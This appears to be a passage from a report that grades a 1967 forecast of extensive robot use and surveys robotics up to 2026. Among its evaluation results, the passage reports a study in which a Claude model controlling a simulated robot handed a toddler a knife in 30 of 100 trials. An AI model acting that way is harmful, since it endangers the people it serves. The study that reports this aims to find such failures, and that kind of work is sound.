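Several of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts count as failures for this reason. They expected women's participation in the American workforce to be 42 per cent in 2000, but it reached that level in 1968. They expected poorer countries to have three-quarters of the world's population by 2000, but the analysts dated this to 1978. The analysts counted the forecast that armed forces would use holograms for three-dimensional satellite reconnaissance as a success and dated it to 2010. They based this partly on a company that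 sold holographic maps to military customers, and admitted that it took "a lot of interpretation".

The rule makes sense for a figure that keeps changing. If the share of women in work passed 42 per cent in 1968 and went on rising, 42 per cent was a poor forecast for 2000. But the rule makes much less sense for an invention, because Kahn and Wiener wrote that the innovations in Table XVIII would usually arrive long before 2000.

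The wide window also makes it easier to succeed by luck. Mullins estimates that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time, but this is an average over forecasts of between 1 and 36 years. The window grows with the length of the forecast. For a 33-year forecast, it covers nearly 21 of the 59 years in which the event can happen in the study's model, so a random guess has a 35 per cent chance. Random guessing would therefore have produced about 11 successes out of 32, and Kahn and Wiener had 12. The model is crude and favours the guesser, because it assumes that every event happens within those 59 years. Even so, comparing long forecasts with the 21 per cent average makes them look better than they should.

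The analysts applied the same rule to a 1975 NASA forecast of a development in robotics for 1995. They dated the development to 1961, 14 years before the forecast, possibly because the first Unimate started work that year. They marked the forecast as a failure with an error of 34 years, then excluded it from the statistical tests as an outlier.

Mullins says that when a predicted technology seemed to have existed already, the researchers suspected they had misunderstood the forecast. That suspicion is sensible for Item 55 too, because Unimates and master-slave manipulators were both in use by 1967. On readings A and B, then, Kahn and Wiener were predicting only how widely people would use such machines.

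### How much use is "extensive"?

The Bryce analysts had a standard dictionary for vague language. "Most" means more than 50 per cent, for instance, and "significant" growth means more than 15 per cent, but there is no entry for "extensive". Elsewhere in the study, Mullins distinguishes between a technology existing and people adopting it. In one example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace did not.

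When a word wasn't in the dictionary, the analysts had to decide what it meant. In 1983 the research organisation Battelle forecast that family farm corporations and partnerships would become common in the United States by 2000. The analyst found that family-held corporations had 4 per cent of farms in 1997, assumed this was enough to be "common", and marked the forecast a success. Another grader could just as reasonably have required 20 per cent.

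The effect on Item 55 would be large. If a grader applied the 4 per cent threshold to the number of robots per worker, which would be no less arbitrary, German car making in 2001 would pass easily, with about 9 robots for every 100 workers. German manufacturing as a whole would fail, with little more than one.

In another robot forecast in the database, a RAND panel predicted in 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The panel did not define a high-IQ machine, so the analysts had to. They decided that it must be a "thinker" that could start and finish complex tasks "unbidden by humans", and concluded that no machine fully met that description even in 2018. This definition is demanding, and a grader who accepted a computer that could beat the world chess champion might have passed the forecast. A machine that acts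 unbidden is also nearly the opposite of one "slaved" to humans, so the two forecasts could easily get different grades from the same evidence.

Graders who agreed on what counted as "extensive" could still disagree about the dates. The Bryce study used a window from 1990 to 2010 for forecasts about a single year, but when a forecast gave a range of years, the analysts used that range. Item 55 could be treated either way. Kahn and Wiener wrote of innovations achieved before the year 2000, which suggests a single date, but the title of their Table XVIII refers to the last third of the twentieth century, which is a range. This report's table shows how the result would change depending on when a grader thought extensive use began.

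| Start of extensive use | Window of 1990 to 2010 | Window of 1967 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Failure (too early) | Failure (too early) |
| 1985 | Failure (too early) | Success |
| 1999 | Success | Success |
| 2005 | Success | Failure (too late) |

On reading A, someone who counted car makers' reliance on welding robots as extensive use would say the forecast came true in the 1970s or 1980s, so it would fail under the first window for coming true too soon. Someone who required about 750,000 industrial robots at work would say it came true around 1999, so it would succeed under both windows. Reading B has the same problem, since nuclear laboratories relied on master-slave manipulators before Kahn and Wiener wrote their list, while surgeons were only starting to use the da Vinci surgical robot in 2000. Only reading C gives the same result under both windows, because general-purpose robot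 helpers were not in wide use in 2000 or in 2010.

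## Robots and remote control after the deadline, 2001 to 2026

A forecast that had not come true by 2000 could have been wrong only about the date. The three readings of Item 55 have fared quite differently since 2000.

### Many more robots (reading A)

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That is nearly seven times as many as in 2000. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, about six times the number sold in 2000, which was a record at the time. The IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If anything, the comparisons with 2000 understate the growth, because the older totals included Japanese machines that would not count as robots today.

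Much of the growth came from China. Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total and more than three times as many as the world bought in 2000. Japan had almost half of the world's robots in 2001 but installed only about 36,000 in 2025, slightly fewer than the United States.

Robots have also spread outside factories. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 per cent more than in 2024, according to *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). The largest group, 117,000, was for transport and logistics. At the end of 2001, only about 12,000 professional service robots of all kinds were in use.

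On this reading, someone who thought robots were not yet in extensive use in 2000 could reasonably call the forecast early. German manufacturing had 127 robots for every 10,000 workers in 2001 and 429, or one for every 23 workers, in 2023, according to the IFR. If "extensive" meant one robot for every 25 workers, German manufacturing reached that level in about 2022. That ratio is 4 per cent, the same share that one analyst accepted as "common" for family farm corporations.

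### Cheap remote control (reading B)

In September 2001 a surgeon in New York removed a patient's gallbladder in Strasbourg by controlling a robot over a fibre-optic link. Bradley had hoped for this kind of work at a distance in the 1960s, but it remained unusual. Surgeons adopted teleoperation mostly for patients in the same room, because it let them operate through small incisions. By the end of 2024 hospitals had nearly 10,000 of Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robots, and surgeons used them for about 2.7 million operations that year.

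Remote-controlled work undersea grew much less. The Deepwater Horizon oil well, which blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, was about 1,500 metres down, too deep for divers, so engineers used remotely operated vehicles to cut pipes and fit the cap that stopped the leak. These vehicles are essential offshore, but the industry does not need very many. Oceaneering, the largest operator, has about 250 of the heavy working type.

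Drones increased the number of remotely controlled machines far more. Ukraine's government reported that the country made more than two million in 2024. Many were small craft costing a few hundred dollars each, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target. The underwater and medical robots of 2001 cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Like every teleoperated machine, a drone still needs an operator, but armies are willing to pay for pilots who can stay several kilometres from the fighting.

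Millions of remotely steered machines were in use in the mid-2020s, though not every drone fits reading B. Some fly a stored route, and software increasingly takes over for the last few hundred metres of an attack. On a strict view of "extensive", reading B came true about 25 years late, and mostly in a war.

### How a steered robot learns to work alone

Remote control has also become a way to teach robots. ALOHA, a two-armed machine that researchers at Stanford and other institutions built in 2023 for less than $20,000, has one pair of arms that a person moves by hand and another pair that copies them. This is Goertz's master-slave arrangement again, without the force feedback that he considered so important. Other systems use a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. The method usually works like this:

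1. An operator steers the robot through a task. A computer records the camera images, the position of each joint and the operator's commands, many times a second.
2. The operator repeats the task, often hundreds of times, with the objects in different places.
3. Engineers train a neural network on the recordings. For each recorded moment, the network receives the images and joint positions and predicts the operator's next command. If the operator turned the wrist by 5 degrees and the network predicted 8, the error is 3 degrees, and the training software slightly adjusts the network to reduce it. It does this millions of times.
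4. Engineers connect the network to the robot in place of the operator. It receives live images and issues commands, the robot moves, and new images come in.

The method is weakest when the network controls the arm itself. A small mistake moves the arm to a position the operator never used, so the network has no example to follow and its next command is likely to be worse. One remedy is for a person to take over when the robot goes wrong and add the correction to the recordings. ALOHA's builders also had the network predict a short run of movements at a time, which leaves fewer chances for errors to build up. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, their robot could slot a battery into place or open a small plastic cup 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

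If the recordings from teleoperation can train a robot to do the job alone, a company pays for the operator only temporarily and can spread that cost over every robot that runs the same software.

### Humanoids with an operator on call

The robot company 1X applied this idea to housework. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned its first American deliveries for 2026. According to 1X, NEO could open doors, fetch objects and switch off lights without help. Owners could book a 1X employee wearing a headset to steer the robot through a chore it had not learned, and the company could learn from the recording.

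When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, a person controlled everything she saw it do. It took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Buyers also had to accept that a stranger would sometimes see inside their homes through the robot's cameras, although 1X promised to blur people and let owners put rooms off limits.

NEO was therefore on sale as a reading C machine but relied on reading B operation for most chores. It comes close to a literal robot "slaved" to a human, except that the human is a remote employee.

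### From the Roomba to general-purpose robots (reading C)

The first home robot to sell in large numbers, the Roomba, only vacuumed floors. The American company iRobot released it in 2002 for about $200, a fifth of what Moravec had thought a consumer robot would have to cost. It avoided the navigation problems that had defeated earlier mobile robots, mainly by working without a map. It spiralled, followed walls and bounced off furniture until it had probably covered the floor. If it missed a patch, it would usually clean it another day, and if it got stuck, the owner picked it up.

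iRobot had sold more than five million home robots by 2010, the end of the window that the Bryce analysts would allow for a forecast about 2000. The company later added cameras and maps, and its total passed 50 million, but cheaper Chinese rivals took much of the market and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. All these machines count under reading A, but a robot that can only clean floors does nothing for reading C.

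*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of optimistic predictions about robots. One Wall Street analyst said in 1983 that personal robots would need another ten years to find their real market, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in his country to have a robot by 2020. The 2026 results are better evidence than predictions, but they come from narrow tests.

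In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. Google DeepMind tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers, succeeding 96 per cent of the time (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). A second model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

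A Unimate could not have done this, because it needed every part to be in exactly the same place. But the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each took or how fast the line was running. If the 96% figure is for a single bracket rather than a whole order, and failures are independent, the robot would fill a ten-bracket order without a mistake only about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ = 0.66).

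The model did less well on jobs closer to housework. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it succeeded 93 per cent of the time at closing a toolbox lid, 75 per cent at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52 per cent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The earlier model it was compared with scored 0, 29 and 0 per cent. However, humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* records that Google DeepMind had reported 32 per cent on a dustpan task for Gemini Robotics 2 in July, so the size of the improvement probably depends on the robot hand and the set-up.

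Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested whether general language models, not built specifically for robots, could operate a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

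OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor belt. Every model also walked the robot to its goal each time without disturbing a package. If those walks count as full successes, these four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other tasks.

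Ordinary chores were the hardest. Across all the models, the robot got a dish into the dishwasher rack in five of 90 attempts, and it never ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. The dishwasher task required loading just one dish, in a simulation where no real plate could break. The UN's statisticians had thought that robots might be emptying dishwashers by about 2015.

A useful helper must also understand its surroundings. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and models often failed to understand their surroundings. The experimenters designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often robots would fail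 in a real home. They suggest that a robot can obey an instruction and still be unsafe to leave alone with a child.

Reading C had therefore not come true by December 2026, although researchers had built machines that could do parts of what it described. Calling the forecast "early" is fairer now than it was in 2000, when no robot could do most of these tasks at all.

### Brooks and the humanoid builders

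Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, thinks the wait will be long. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies are collecting the wrong data, because videos and most teleoperated demonstrations record how a hand looks as it works but not what it feels. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people rely on them constantly. When experimenters numbed a volunteer's fingertips, she took several times as long to light a match, though she could still see it clearly.

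Brooks also thinks that walking humanoids are dangerous to stand near. They stay upright by constantly putting energy into their movements, and a robot twice as large in every direction has eight times the mass, so a fall releases far more energy. He holds that a robot technology needs at least ten years of improvement after the first laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9 per cent of the time, and another ten for each further nine in that figure. In January 2026 he predicted that deployed robots would still be far less dexterous than people after 2036.

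Robot builders have mostly responded with results. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains models for many kinds of robot, used only cameras to insert a key and spread peanut butter. The man who had set these tasks as a challenge told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected them to need force sensing and had "wildly underestimated" what vision could do. Enough extra demonstrations had solved the problem. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports a similar argument about deployment from Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, who said that Apollo 2 improved markedly after a few weeks of additional training and lost little when it moved to Mercedes-Benz's real lines. Some builders are hedging by adding touch sensors. Figure, an American humanoid company, put them in the fingertips of the robot it announced in October 2025.

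Brooks has been wrong about one part of this, the role of language. Samuel Greengard's *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?* quotes him as saying that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in November 2026 language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed for robot control. Playground, whose business is evaluating robot models, also found that the share of tasks the best system could complete at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months, after taking the whole previous year to rise from 17 to 25. Performance on precision tasks, where Brooks's argument about touch should apply most, had shown no measurable progress that year and then improved sharply.

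His argument about reliability has held up better. Playground itself reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. If the recent pace holds, it projects that the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test by late 2027, at about $12 per task. That would be rapid progress by the standards of the past sixty years. But a household that gave such a robot ten equally hard chores a day would still face about one failure a day and pay about $120 daily.
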